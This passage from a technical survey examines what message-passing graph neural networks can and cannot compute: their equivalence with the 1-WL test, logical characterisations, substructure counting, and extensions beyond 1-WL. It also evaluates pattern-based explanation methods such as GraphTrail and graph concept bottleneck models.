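The objection has much less force against the upper bound, which holds for small and badly trained networks as well as large ones, because limited resources can only make a network merge more patterns. Rounding creates one small exception. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give slightly different results, and the values computed for two vertices with the same pattern may differ in their last digits. These differences are rounding errors and should not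 count in an explanation.

The theorem does not guarantee how far apart the embeddings are. Two patterns count as distinguished even if their vectors differ only in the tenth decimal place, but a classifier needs a larger gap to work on new graphs. Amir and colleagues prove that sums of this kind can never keep distances within fixed proportions, even when they are injective. For a smooth function $f$, moving two equal inputs apart, from $\{\!\{x,x\}\!\}$ to $\{\!\{x-\delta,x+\delta\}\!\}$, changes the sum by only about $f''(x)\,\delta^2$. With $\delta=0.01$, the change is about one ten-thousandth of $f''(x)$. Aggregations that sort the neighbours' values instead of adding them can avoid this loss.

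## Graph properties that message passing can and cannot detect

The equivalence with 1-WL is about whether some network can tell a given pair of graphs apart. Claims in explanations are usually stronger, such as that a network detects nitro groups. A network computes a property in this stronger sense only if, with fixed weights, it gives the right answer at every vertex of every graph.

Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues (2020) show in *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* that networks can distinguish particular pairs of vertices by a property that no single network can detect in every graph. If one chain has ten red vertices and another is the same except that its last vertex is green, a network with nine layers can give their first vertices different embeddings. Deeper networks can do the same for longer chains. But no single network can decide, at the first vertex of every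 chain, whether the graph contains a green vertex. If the network has $L$ layers and the chain has $L+2$ vertices, the last vertex is $L+1$ steps away, so its colour cannot affect the first vertex's embedding. No number of layers would help if the green vertex were in a part of the graph unconnected to the first vertex, because no message passes between unconnected parts.

### Properties that a network can compute

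A vertex property is first-order if a finite formula can define it using labels, edges, equality, "not", "and", "or", and the quantifiers "some vertex" and "every vertex". Barceló and colleagues proved that, among these properties, message-passing networks compute exactly the ones that graded modal logic can express. Formulas in this logic can count neighbours, and every 1-WL colour has a formula that defines it.

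One half of the proof turns a formula into a network. The formula for the nitrogen atom of a nitro group requires a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours that have no other neighbour. Each vertex has a vector containing a constant 1, an entry $N$ that is 1 for nitrogen, an entry $O$ that is 1 for oxygen, and four more entries that start at 0. Let $\mathrm{clip}(x)$ be 0 if $x$ is below 0, 1 if $x$ is above 1, and $x$ otherwise, and let $\Sigma$ be the sum over a vertex's neighbours.

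| Entry | Update | Meaning of the value 1 | Correct from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ | $\mathrm{clip}(\Sigma 1-1)$ | at least two neighbours | 1 |
| $q$ | $\mathrm{clip}(O-p)$ | an oxygen with at most one neighbour | 2 |
| $r$ | $\mathrm{clip}(\Sigma q-1)$ | at least two such oxygens next to it | 3 |
| $s$ | $\mathrm{clip}(N+r-1)$ | a nitro group's nitrogen | 4 |

Every layer uses the same weights and recomputes all four entries. Some early values are wrong. For example, an oxygen between two carbons has $q=1$ after the first layer, because $p$ was still 0 when the layer computed $q$. The second layer corrects this. After four layers, $s$ is correct at every atom of every molecule. The same construction works for any graded modal formula, with one entry for each part of the formula.

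The other half shows that networks cannot compute any other first-order properties. An $L$-layer network gives the same answer at any two vertices that have the same colour after $L$ rounds. Barceló and colleagues use a theorem by Otto to show that every first-order property with this invariance can be written as a graded modal formula. The argument does not depend on the aggregation or update functions, so better ones would not let networks compute more first-order properties.

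Message passing networks can also compute some properties that first-order logic cannot express. A network with sum aggregation can check whether a vertex has more red neighbours than blue ones by subtracting one count from the other. No first-order formula can do this for all graphs, because it would have to compare counts of any size. *The Polynomial Counting Capabilities of Message Passing Neural Networks* (2026) identifies restrictions on the input graphs under which networks with mean aggregation can decide polynomial conditions on counts, such as whether the square of one count exceeds another.

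The restriction makes no difference for molecules, because atoms have few neighbours and there are finitely many elements. Any yes-or-no output of an $L$-layer network at an atom is therefore equivalent to an "or" of finitely many colour formulas.

### A readout in every layer

In the networks discussed so far, a readout combines the vertex embeddings only once, after the last layer. Barceló and colleagues also study networks in which every layer has a readout and passes the result back to all vertices. One such layer can decide whether a vertex is red and the graph also contains a blue vertex, no matter how far apart they are.

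"The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks" proves that message-passing networks with a global readout in each layer can compute every vertex property definable in two-variable logic with counting, the logic that matches 1-WL. Formulas in this logic can refer to non-neighbours. For example, a formula may require a red vertex and, somewhere not adjacent to it, a vertex with at least two blue neighbours. The network cannot send messages along missing edges, but it can count the vertices with at least two blue neighbours, both in the whole graph and among the red vertex's own neighbours. If the first number is larger, a suitable non-neighbour exists. (This may be the red vertex itself, because it is not its own neighbour.) A single readout after the local layers also suffices in theory, but the network then has to encode each vertex's surroundings as a number and decode it afterwards.

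Barceló and colleagues also tested whether training finds such networks. They trained on 5,000 graphs of 50 to 100 vertices and tested on graphs of similar and larger size. For "red, and the graph contains a blue vertex", a network with one readout layer was always right. Networks with seven layers and no readout reached about 89% on chains and 96% on random graphs. About 80% of the vertices lack the property, so always answering "no" would score about 80%. The higher score on random graphs fits the theory, because their vertices are closer together.

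For harder formulas, training may not find suitable weights even though the theorem guarantees that they exist. On a property with three nested conditions on non-neighbours, networks with three readout layers reached 82% accuracy on the training graphs and 75% on larger ones. Adding readouts did not help on a benchmark of protein interactions, where networks scored 97.5 without them and 95.4 with them (F1, out of 100).

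### Beyond two-variable logic

Barceló and colleagues left open whether two-variable counting logic covers all the first-order properties that readout networks can compute. Hauke and Wałęga (2025) proved in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2* that it does not. Their example is the property that a directed graph's edges put all its vertices in a strict order, with an edge from each vertex to every later one. The usual definition of this property uses three variables to require that $x$ comes before $z$ whenever $x$ comes before $y$ and $y$ before $z$.

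A network can avoid the third variable by counting. In a strict order, the first vertex has no incoming edges, the second has one, the third has two, and so on. The first layer of Hauke and Wałęga's network gives each vertex with $d$ incoming edges the number $10^d$. The second layer gives each vertex the sum of the numbers of the vertices with edges into it. In a strict order, the fourth vertex gets $1+10+100=111$, and any vertex with $d$ incoming edges gets a number written as $d$ ones. The readout accepts the graph if all vertices have different numbers of incoming edges and every sum has this form.

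This is consistent with the equivalence between 1-WL and two-variable counting logic, because that equivalence is about pairs of graphs. For orders of any fixed size, a two-variable formula can list how many incoming edges each vertex should have, but a formula for all sizes would have to be infinitely long. Hauke and Wałęga show that a formula of depth $\ell$ that counts up to $c$ fails to separate an order of $2(\ell c+1)+1$ vertices from some graph that is not an order. They extend the result to undirected graphs by replacing each directed edge with a three-edge path whose two middle vertices are coloured to encode the direction.

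Their network relies on exponentials and a specially designed readout. Funk and Kojelis (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Expressive Power of GNNs with Global Readout*, obtain the same result with only sums and ReLU. They prove that a directed graph with $n$ vertices is a strict order exactly when it has $\binom n2$ edges and $\binom n3$ directed walks of two steps. For example, a strict order on three vertices has three edges and one such walk, whereas a directed cycle on three vertices has three edges and three such walks. A network can compute both counts as sums, and six layers are enough to check them.

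The extra power exists only when vertices can have arbitrarily many neighbours. Funk and Kojelis prove that if the number of neighbours has an upper limit, the first-order properties that readout networks can compute are exactly those expressible in graded modal logic extended with statements of the form "at least $k$ vertices in the graph satisfy $\varphi$". Molecules meet this condition, so every first-order property a readout network computes on molecules is built from local patterns and counts of the vertices that match them. For example, a readout network can detect a nitro group's nitrogen in a molecule with at least three chlorine atoms.

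### Rings that look alike

Rings are the best-known structures that this logic cannot express. 1-WL gives every vertex of a six-ring and of two separate triangles the same colour, so no message-passing network can tell these graphs apart. Adding a readout to every layer does not change this, because the readout adds the same vector to every vertex in both graphs. Therefore, no such network can determine for all graphs whether a vertex lies on a triangle, whether a graph is connected, or how long its shortest ring is.

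1-WL can fail to distinguish two graphs even when the vertices within each graph do not all look the same. The carbon skeletons of decalin and bicyclopentyl are an example. Decalin consists of two rings of six carbon atoms that share a bond, and bicyclopentyl consists of two rings of five joined by a bond. Both skeletons have ten atoms and eleven bonds, and 1-WL finds the same three classes of atoms in each.

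| Class | Atoms in each molecule | Neighbours of each atom |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | one A, two B |
| B | 4 | one A, one C |
| C | 4 | one B, one C |

Round 1 separates the A atoms, which have three neighbours, from the rest. Round 2 separates the B atoms from the C atoms, because only B atoms are next to an A atom. After that no class splits. The table contains everything 1-WL can detect about either molecule, yet one has six-membered rings and the other has five-membered rings. Adding the hydrogen atoms does not help, because every A atom has one hydrogen, every other carbon has two, and all the bonds are single.

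A network that starts from elements and bond types must therefore predict the same value for both molecules, whatever the property. *Molecular Topological Profile (MOLTOP)* (2024) also shows a pair of non-isomorphic, non-regular molecules that 1-WL cannot separate. Its fingerprint, which uses simple statistics of paths and neighbourhoods, separates them.

### Counting small structures

Chemists and biologists often need to know how many times a structure occurs, not only whether it occurs. In *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?*, Chen, Villar and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways of counting. A subgraph count includes every copy of the pattern, even if the graph has extra edges between the copy's vertices, while an induced count excludes copies with such edges. A triangle contains three three-vertex paths as subgraphs but no induced ones, because the two ends of each path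 are adjacent.

Under one definition, networks can count a pattern if, for any two graphs with different counts, some network gives different outputs. This is weaker than requiring one network to return the right count for every graph, because a different network may be used for each pair. A proof that networks cannot count a pattern in this weaker sense therefore also shows that no single network returns the right count for every graph.

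Networks can count stars as subgraphs. A star with $k\ge 2$ leaves consists of a centre and a choice of $k$ of its neighbours, so a graph contains

$$\sum_{v}\binom{d_v}{k}$$

of them, where $d_v$ is the degree of $v$. A star with two leaves is a path of three vertices, and the formula again gives $1+1+3+0=5$ of them in the triangle with a tail. Chen and colleagues prove that networks can count stars even when vertices and edges carry labels. For unlabelled graphs, they cite an earlier proof that the only other pattern with more than one edge that 1-WL can count is a pair of separate edges. The number of such pairs is the number of all pairs of edges minus the number of two-leaf stars, or $6-5=1$ in the triangle with a tail.

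Chen and colleagues prove that message-passing networks cannot count induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more vertices. For each pattern, they construct two graphs that 1-WL cannot distinguish but that contain different numbers of induced copies. One construction starts with two copies of the pattern, with vertices labelled $v$ in the first and $v'$ in the second.

Suppose the pattern has two non-adjacent vertices $i$ and $j$, and let $i'$ and $j'$ be the corresponding vertices in a second copy of the pattern. Adding the edges $ij$ and $i'j'$ to the two copies gives the first graph, and adding $ij'$ and $i'j$ gives the second. Apart from the primes, a vertex and its copy have the same neighbours, one for one, in both graphs, so the two graphs have the same colour counts. Both copies of the pattern are still induced subgraphs of the second graph. In the first graph, each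 of the two parts has as many vertices as the pattern but one more edge, so the pattern does not occur as an induced subgraph. If the pattern has no missing edge, the construction instead replaces $ij$ and $i'j'$ in the two copies with $ij'$ and $i'j$, which destroys both copies. A path of three vertices and a triangle both lead to the same two graphs, a ring of six vertices and a pair of triangles.

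### When ordinary networks can count after all

Despite these theorems, ordinary networks count substructures quite well on real molecules. Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, trained a simple message-passing network to predict how often each of four patterns occurs, using only the atom types as input. Its AUROC on the test molecules of seven data sets ranged from 0.86 to 1.00.

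The impossibility proofs need particular pairs of graphs, and a given data set may contain none of them. If 1-WL separates all non-isomorphic graphs in a collection, then every function on that collection, including every count, has a network that computes it. This guarantee is of little use by itself, because the network in the proof stores the answer for each graph separately and would have no basis for predicting the count in a new one.

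Pellizzoni and colleagues therefore look for a condition on neighbourhoods instead of whole graphs. They call a collection $(\ell,k)$-identifiable if any two vertices with the same colour after $\ell$ rounds also have the same neighbourhood within $k$ steps, including the edges between neighbours. On such a collection, an $\ell$-layer network with a sum readout can count every pattern that fits within $k$ steps of one of the pattern's vertices. Each colour corresponds to only one neighbourhood, so the network can learn how many copies to count for each colour and add them up.

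For example, vertex 1 of the triangle with a tail and vertex $x$ of its six-vertex acyclic lookalike have the same colour after two rounds, but only vertex 1 has neighbours that are adjacent to each other. The two graphs are therefore not $(2,1)$-identifiable. After three rounds the colours differ, and the graphs are $(3,1)$-identifiable. A three-layer network can then assign 1 to the colours of vertices 1, 2 and 3 and 0 to all other colours. Summing over the vertices of the first graph gives 3, and dividing by 3 gives the right count, because each triangle is counted once at each of its three vertices.

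The size of this network and a standard measure of how many training examples it needs both depend on the number of different colours in the collection, not on the size of the graphs. Pellizzoni and colleagues report that collections rarely violate the condition in practice.

The network in this example, however, detects colours that happen to occur with triangles in its collection, rather than triangles in general. On the eight-vertex lookalike, where all these colours occur twice, it would count two triangles although there are none, and adding layers would not correct the error. A high test score for counting rings therefore reflects the data as much as the network. Whether the count stays correct for new kinds of molecules depends on whether they include lookalikes.

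### How often 1-WL is enough

Almost all large random graphs have colour counts that no other graph shares, and so do all trees. Chemical and social graphs are neither random nor trees, so how often 1-WL can identify them has to be measured. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran 1-WL on eleven standard data sets and recorded the share of non-isomorphic graphs that it identified, meaning that no other graph in the data set had the same colour counts. He also calculated an accuracy ceiling, the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on the data set from the colour counts alone. The table shows the results for six of the data sets, in per cent.

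| Data set | Identified at round 0 | Round 1 | Round 3 | Ceiling at round 0 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 25.0 | 32.3 | 96.3 | 93.1 | 100 |
| NCI1 | 56.3 | 94.2 | 100 | 91.3 | 99.8 |
| PROTEINS | 52.9 | 100 | 100 | 91.9 | 99.7 |
| D&D | 99.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| IMDB-M | 3.8 | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 63.3 |
| REDDIT-B | 19.4 | 100 | 100 | 83.9 | 100 |

After three rounds, only MUTAG still had graphs that 1-WL could not tell apart, about six of them. IMDB-M, a set of social networks around actors, has a low ceiling because only 19% of its graphs are unique and many identical graphs belong to different classes, so no method that uses only the graph could do better. Removing the vertex labels lowered the ceilings only slightly, to 96.8% for MUTAG, 99.4% for NCI1 and 97.5% for PROTEINS after three rounds.

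Zopf concludes that the limits of 1-WL do not restrict network performance on these data sets. The numbers support this for fitting the data, but a graph counts as identified if it differs from all others in any way, even one that has nothing to do with its class. In the D&D row, counting the labels identifies 99.3% of the proteins and allows perfect accuracy without using a single edge. A classifier that reaches the highest possible accuracy may have memorised one answer for each set of colour counts. The measurements are therefore weak evidence about whether a network can compute the structure that matters, such as a ring of a particular size, in molecules it has not seen.

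They do show that training often limits a network more than 1-WL does. A one-layer GIN fitted only 92.6% of the PROTEINS graphs and 88.1% of those in NCI109, a data set similar to NCI1, although one round of 1-WL would have allowed 99.7% on both. The more recent *What Expressivity Theory Misses* (Kemper et al., 2025) supports this. It measures how hard a task is for message passing, not just whether it is possible, and finds that the measure's predictions correlate with how well networks perform.

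Benchmarks built from counterexamples cannot show how often the limit matters. BREC, for example, consists of 400 pairs of graphs that its designers chose so that 1-WL cannot distinguish the graphs in any pair (*On the Expressive Power of Implicit Line-Graph Higher-Order Weisfeiler--Leman*, 2026). A high score proves that a method goes beyond 1-WL, but real data may contain few such pairs. The evidence suggests that the limit seldom matters for classification on familiar data. It matters more when the target depends directly on rings, or when the data contain pairs such as decalin and bicyclopentyl.

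### Ways past 1-WL

Navuluru, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation*, list the assumptions behind the 1-WL limit, including that the network works on single vertices, that the vertices carry no identifiers, and that the network has no other access to the graph's structure. Each method that exceeds the limit drops one of these assumptions. We can compare the gains using homomorphism counts. Two graphs are indistinguishable to plain message passing exactly when every tree has the same number of homomorphisms into both, and each extension counts further patterns in addition to trees.

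| Extension | Patterns whose homomorphism counts it can use |
|---|---|
| None | trees |
| Number of triangles at each vertex as an input | also trees with triangles attached to their nodes |
| Separate runs, each with one marked vertex | also graphs that lose all their cycles when one vertex is removed |
| Two-dimensional test, which colours pairs of vertices | also all graphs of treewidth 2, including every ring |
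| Unique identifiers | all graphs |

For example, marking one vertex lets 1-WL separate a six-ring from a pair of triangles in two rounds. In the ring, each neighbour of the marked vertex is adjacent to it and to an ordinary vertex, whereas in a triangle the two neighbours are adjacent to it and to each other. In general, a homomorphism from a ring becomes a walk that starts and ends at the marked vertex, and a network can count such walks because the mark shows where they end. Papp and Wattenhofer (2022), in *A Theoretical Comparison of Graph Neural Network Extensions*, compare methods of this kind with substructure counts and higher-order tests. In many cases, each of two extensions can separate graphs that the other cannot, so there is no single ranking.

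Homomorphism counts also determine which subgraphs an extension can count. According to *Homomorphism Expressivity of Spectral Invariant Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a model can count the copies of a pattern if and only if its list of usable patterns contains the pattern and every graph formed by merging non-adjacent vertices in it. This is why the two-dimensional test can count rings of up to seven vertices but not of eight. Merging vertices in a ring of eight can produce a graph of four vertices that are all adjacent to one another, with the ring running along its six edges and repeating two of them. That graph has treewidth 3, so it is not on the test's list. A ring of seven is too short to cover all six edges.

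Each extension has a drawback. The two-dimensional test must store a colour for every pair of vertices, or a million colours for a graph with a thousand vertices. Substructure counts require someone to choose the substructures in advance. Papp and Wattenhofer warn that networks with identifiers may need training on an unreasonable number of numberings or may generalise poorly. Random colours are a milder variant of identifiers. *The Expressive Power of Random-Feature MPNNs Across Graph Sizes* (2026) proves that if vertices carry $k$ colours, a network with a number of layers proportional to $k$ can find any copy of a $k$-vertex tree whose vertices all have different colours. The different colours prevent the network from using the same vertex twice, a repetition that colour refinement cannot rule out. However, the required vector length grows exponentially with $k$.

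## Subtree patterns as concepts in explanations

Message-passing networks respond only to what subtree patterns record, so the patterns are an obvious vocabulary for explaining these networks. For the vocabulary to work in practice, four things have to be true:

1. The network's output for a graph depends only on how often each pattern of a fixed height occurs in it.
2. A data set contains few enough patterns to list and compare them all.
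3. A small selection of these patterns decides most predictions.
4. People can read the patterns.

The output of a message-passing network provably depends on the counts of subtree patterns, and there is a provable limit on how many patterns there are. Whether a few of them are enough to explain the output has to be tested, and the answer may differ for every network and data set. It is still not known whether people can interpret the patterns.

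### The output as a sum over patterns

Take a network with $L$ layers and a sum readout. All vertices with the same pattern $P$ of height $L$ have the same embedding, which we can call $h_P$. Grouping the vertices of a graph by pattern turns the readout into

$$h_G=\sum_{v\in V}h_v^{(L)}=\sum_{P}N_P(G)\,h_P,$$

where $N_P(G)$ is again the number of vertices with pattern $P$. In the two-layer GIN from the first section, the patterns $e$, $f$ and $g$ of the triangle with a tail have the embeddings 10, 12 and 6. They occur two, one and one times, which gives $2\cdot10+12+6=38$, the same total as adding up the four vertices.

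A mean readout divides this sum by the number of vertices, and a maximum readout depends only on which patterns occur. *GRAPHTRAIL* (Armgaan, Dalmia et al., 2024) derives the formulas for the sum and the mean and builds an explanation method on them. Its proof assumes layers without degree weights, so for GCN the patterns must again be one level taller.

If a linear classifier with weights $w$ and constant $b$ follows the sum readout, the score of a graph is

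$$w\cdot h_G+b=b+\sum_P N_P(G)\,(w\cdot h_P).$$

Each occurrence of $P$ then adds the fixed amount $w\cdot h_P$, as in a classifier built on the Weisfeiler-Lehman subtree kernel. A table of these amounts would be a complete and exact explanation, although it might have thousands of rows. Many networks apply an MLP after the readout instead, so the effect of one more occurrence depends on what else the graph contains.

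The formula requires the counts of all patterns. It does not imply that a subset of them is enough, or that knowing which patterns occur is as good as knowing how often each one occurs.

### How many candidates there are

Each vertex is the root of exactly one pattern of height $L$, so a data set cannot contain more patterns of that height than vertices. Mutagenicity, a data set of 4,337 molecules, has about 131,000 vertices. By contrast, a single molecule with 30 atoms has $2^{30}$ sets of atoms, or about a billion, and each set induces a subgraph. *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* (2025) gives the same reason for searching among trees. It adds that one run of the network yields the embeddings of all the trees, because each tree's embedding is that of its root, while other methods run the network again for every subgraph.

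This comparison slightly overstates the advantage of trees. Each vertex also has only one neighbourhood within $L$ steps, so the saving comes from considering only structures centred on a vertex. Trees do have two advantages over neighbourhoods. Testing whether two rooted trees are isomorphic takes linear time, and vertices with different neighbourhoods may share a tree, which shortens the list without merging vertices that the network could distinguish.

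A list that grows only linearly can still be long, as the pattern counts for social networks showed. Finding the useful entries also takes time. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method of Armgaan and colleagues took over five hours on Mutagenicity and did not finish within 12 hours on a larger Reddit collection.

### Rules made from local explanations

*Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduced GLGExplainer, the main predecessor of pattern-based rules. It starts from local explanations, meaning explanations of single predictions, rather than from subtree patterns. An existing method, PGExplainer, marks the edges that seem most important for the network's prediction on each graph. GLGExplainer cuts the marked part into connected pieces, turns each piece into a vector with a small GIN,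 and assigns it to the nearest of a few learned prototypes. A final component learns a logical formula that reproduces the network's predictions from the prototypes found in each graph.

One of the test datasets, BAMultiShapes, consists of 1,000 artificial graphs, each a random base graph with up to three shapes attached (a house, a grid and a wheel). Graphs with exactly two of the shapes belong to class 1 and all others to class 0. The network that Azzolin and colleagues trained misclassified every training graph with all three shapes, and the formula from GLGExplainer reproduced this mistake. An explanation of a network should reproduce its mistakes, since a formula that stated the correct rule would have described the data instead.

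Azzolin and colleagues reported a fidelity of 0.96 on BAMultiShapes and 0.81 on Mutagenicity. Fidelity is the share of test graphs on which the explanation and the network agree. Armgaan and colleagues obtained 0.48 and 0.62 when they ran the published code. On Mutagenicity, they traced the difference to the local explainer, whose code kept only training graphs that contained the chemical groups it was supposed to discover. When they included all training graphs, the local explanations became more varied and the fidelity fell. On BAMultiShapes, they could not reproduce the original local explanations even after extensive tuning.

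### GraphTrail step by step

GraphTrail, the method of Armgaan and colleagues, explains an already trained network without using local explanations. It first unfolds every vertex of every graph into a tree of height $L$ and writes each tree as a string in a standard order, so that isomorphic trees have the same string. This gives the list of distinct patterns and their counts in each graph. The method computes and stores the embedding of each pattern once, and can then obtain the embedding of any graph by looking up and adding stored vectors, without passing messages.

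The second step ranks the patterns by their Shapley values, a way of dividing a joint result among the players of a cooperative game. Here the players are the $m$ patterns. For a set $S$ of patterns, the readout includes only the vertices whose pattern is in $S$, and $V(S)$ is the sum, over all graphs, of the logarithm of the probability that the network then gives to the correct class. The Shapley value of pattern $i$ is

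$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\big(V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)\big).$$

This is the average improvement from adding pattern $i$, taken over all orders in which the patterns could join. Suppose there are only two patterns, $p$ and $q$, and $V$ is $-10$ with neither, $-6$ with $p$ alone, $-9$ with $q$ alone and $-2$ with both. Adding $p$ raises $V$ by 4 if it joins first and by 7 if it joins second, so its value is 5.5. The value of $q$ is the average of 1 and 4, or 2.5, and the two values add up to the total improvement of 8. With thousands of patterns, there are too many sets to try, so GraphTrail estimates the values from a sample. A faster version that also uses only part of the training graphs loses at most 0.04 in fidelity.

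The last step searches for a Boolean formula over the $k$ highest-ranked patterns for each class, using "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of". An evolutionary algorithm starts from random formulas, changes and recombines the better ones, and minimises

$$\text{disagreements with the network}+\alpha\cdot\text{length of the formula}.$$

Larger values of $\alpha$ favour shorter formulas. Users increase $k$ until fidelity stops improving.

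The ranking has two weaknesses. First, it measures how much a pattern helps the network predict the correct class, although the aim is to explain what the network does. A pattern that regularly leads to wrong predictions lowers $V$, so it gets a low or negative value and may never reach the formula search, even if it determines many predictions. Second, leaving a vertex out of the readout does not remove its influence, because it still appears in its neighbours' patterns and has already affected their embeddings.

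### How faithful the formulas are

Armgaan and colleagues tested GraphTrail on three-layer networks. They used GIN for BAMultiShapes and NCI1. For MUTAG and Mutagenicity, they used a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The table shows fidelity for both explanation methods and for a version of GraphTrail that picks its patterns at random. The last two columns compare the formula and the network with the true classes.

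| Data set | GLGExplainer | GraphTrail | GraphTrail, random patterns | Accuracy of GraphTrail's formula | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| MUTAG | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| NCI1 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GraphTrail is clearly better than its predecessor, and it also scored higher when Geng and colleagues measured fidelity on the subgraphs shown to users (79.8% against 31.1% on BAMultiShapes, 65.9% against 39.0% on Mutagenicity). Its results on molecules are still modest. With two classes, a formula that always gives the network's more common answer has a fidelity of at least 0.5. A fidelity of 0.72 means that the formula's answer differs from the network's on more than a quarter of the molecules.

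With GAT on BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail's fidelity was 1.00 and GLGExplainer's was 0.93, but GraphTrail's perfect score is meaningless because the network's accuracy was only 0.5. The network had probably learned to give nearly every graph the same class, and a formula can reproduce that without using any patterns.

Fidelity levelled off at about 50 patterns on most data sets, and random patterns did much worse than selected ones, so some patterns matter more than others. However, random selection is a weak baseline when many patterns are rare, because patterns that most graphs lack are of little use in a formula. A comparison with the 50 most common patterns would be more informative. On Mutagenicity and NCI1, the remaining disagreements might come from patterns outside the selection or from the restriction to short Boolean formulas.

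### Presence without number

Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that GraphTrail's formulas cannot express how often a concept occurs. A formula can require that a concept is present or absent, but not that it occurs at least twice.

For example, the triangle with a tail and its eight-vertex lookalike contain the same patterns in different numbers. A network with a sum readout can classify the two graphs differently, but every formula about which patterns are present is either true for both or false for both.

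For this reason, *Concept Graph Convolutions* (Magister and Liò, 2026) represents each graph by the frequencies of its concepts. One of its test collections, STARS, requires counting because the task is to tell whether a graph has one, two or more attached stars. GraphTrail could be extended with statements such as "at least two vertices have pattern $P$", but each pattern would then add several symbols to an already difficult search.

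### A network that predicts concepts first

GraphTrail approximates a trained network with a formula, whereas a concept bottleneck model builds the explanation into the network. It predicts a list of named concepts from the input, then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The design was first used for images. *Revealing Combinatorial Reasoning of GNNs via Graph Concept Bottleneck Layer* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to graphs in the graph concept bottleneck model (GCBM), which uses subtree patterns as the concepts.

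For each height from 1 to 4, GCBM lists all patterns in the training data and keeps the 64 with the highest information gain, which measures how much knowing a pattern's count reduces uncertainty about the class. Suppose 100 graphs are split evenly between two classes, and a pattern occurs once in each of 40 graphs from one class and 10 from the other. Without knowing the pattern's count, the uncertainty is 1 bit. Among the graphs with the pattern, 80% belong to one class, and among the rest, 80% belong to the other, so 0.72 bits of uncertainty remain in each group. The information gain is therefore 0.28 bits.

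Each graph then gets a score between 0 and 1 for every selected pattern. The score is the cosine similarity between the graph's count vector at that height and a vector with a single 1 in the pattern's position, which simplifies to

$$c_P(G)=\frac{N_P(G)}{\sqrt{\sum_Q N_Q(G)^2}}.$$

At height 1, the triangle with a tail has two vertices with pattern $b$ and one each with $c$ and $d$, so the scores are $2/\sqrt6\approx0.82$ for $b$ and 0.41 for $c$ and $d$. The eight-vertex lookalike has counts of 4, 2 and 2, which give the same scores. GCBM's concept labels therefore record the relative frequencies of patterns, not just their presence, but they still cannot separate these two graphs.

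A four-layer GIN learns to predict the scores. Each layer produces 64 numbers for the graph, one for each selected pattern of the corresponding height, and a linear layer computes the class from all 256. Training minimises

$$\lambda_c\,\mathcal L_c+\mathcal L_y+\lambda_r R.$$

The concept loss $\mathcal L_c$ is the squared difference between predicted and true concept scores. The classification loss $\mathcal L_y$ penalises wrong class predictions, and $R$ is the sum of the absolute values of the linear layer's weights, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. The two $\lambda$s set the balance between these three terms. After training, the linear layer's weights show exactly how much each predicted score contributes to each class.

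A second version, GCBM-E, gets its concept scores from a small version of the language model BERT. It treats each pattern as a word and each graph as a sentence that lists its vertices' patterns in alphabetical order of their codes. BERT learns to fill in hidden words, which gives every pattern a vector, and patterns that occur alongside similar patterns tend to get similar vectors. The graph's vector is the sum of its patterns' vectors, and the concept score is the cosine similarity between the graph's vector and the pattern's. This captures relations between patterns that exact counting misses. But a graph can now have a high score for a pattern it does not contain, so the score no longer reliably shows whether the concept is present.

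The extra step can be slow. On COLLAB, a collection of social networks, listing the patterns took Niu and colleagues nearly five hours and training the language model another eleven.

### Accuracy with selected and random concepts

Niu and colleagues report higher accuracy with built-in explanations, which often reduce it. GCBM-E was more accurate than an ordinary GIN on all ten benchmarks, by 4.8 points on average, and GCBM was more accurate than the GIN on all except PROTEINS. Part of this gain may be unrelated to the concepts, because Niu and colleagues gave their own network extra connections between layers and tuned its training settings, while they ran the competing methods with default settings.

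They also present a proof that GCBM must rank graphs better than an ordinary network when one class is rare. In one step, they conclude that an ordinary network's scores have nearly the same distribution in both classes. If this were true, the network's AUROC would be about 50%, but in the experiments on two such data sets, GIN scored 84.6% and 80.6%. GCBM-E did score higher, with 88.8% and 86.2%, but the proof does not explain why.

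The most revealing experiment replaces the selected patterns with random ones.

| Model | MUTAG | COX2 | DHFR | IMDB-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 89.4 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 50.9 |
| GCBM-E | 93.6 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 53.1 |
| GCBM-E with random concepts | 92.5 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 53.0 |
| GCBM-E with GCN in place of GIN | 87.7 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 52.2 |

Using random concepts lowers performance by 0.1 to 1.1 points, which is less than the variation between test folds, and the model still beats GIN on all four data sets. Niu and colleagues take the drop as evidence that selecting concepts by information gain matters, but its small size seems more important. If the network reached its decisions through the meaning of the selected patterns, replacing them with arbitrary ones should lower performance substantially. Changing the type of network lowers it by at least as much on every data set and by over five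 times as much on MUTAG.

A harmless explanation is that patterns overlap and depend on one another, so 64 random patterns per height may contain much of the same information as the best 64. For small heights the two lists may even be nearly identical, since a similar IMDB collection that Schulz and colleagues examined has only 65 patterns of height 1.

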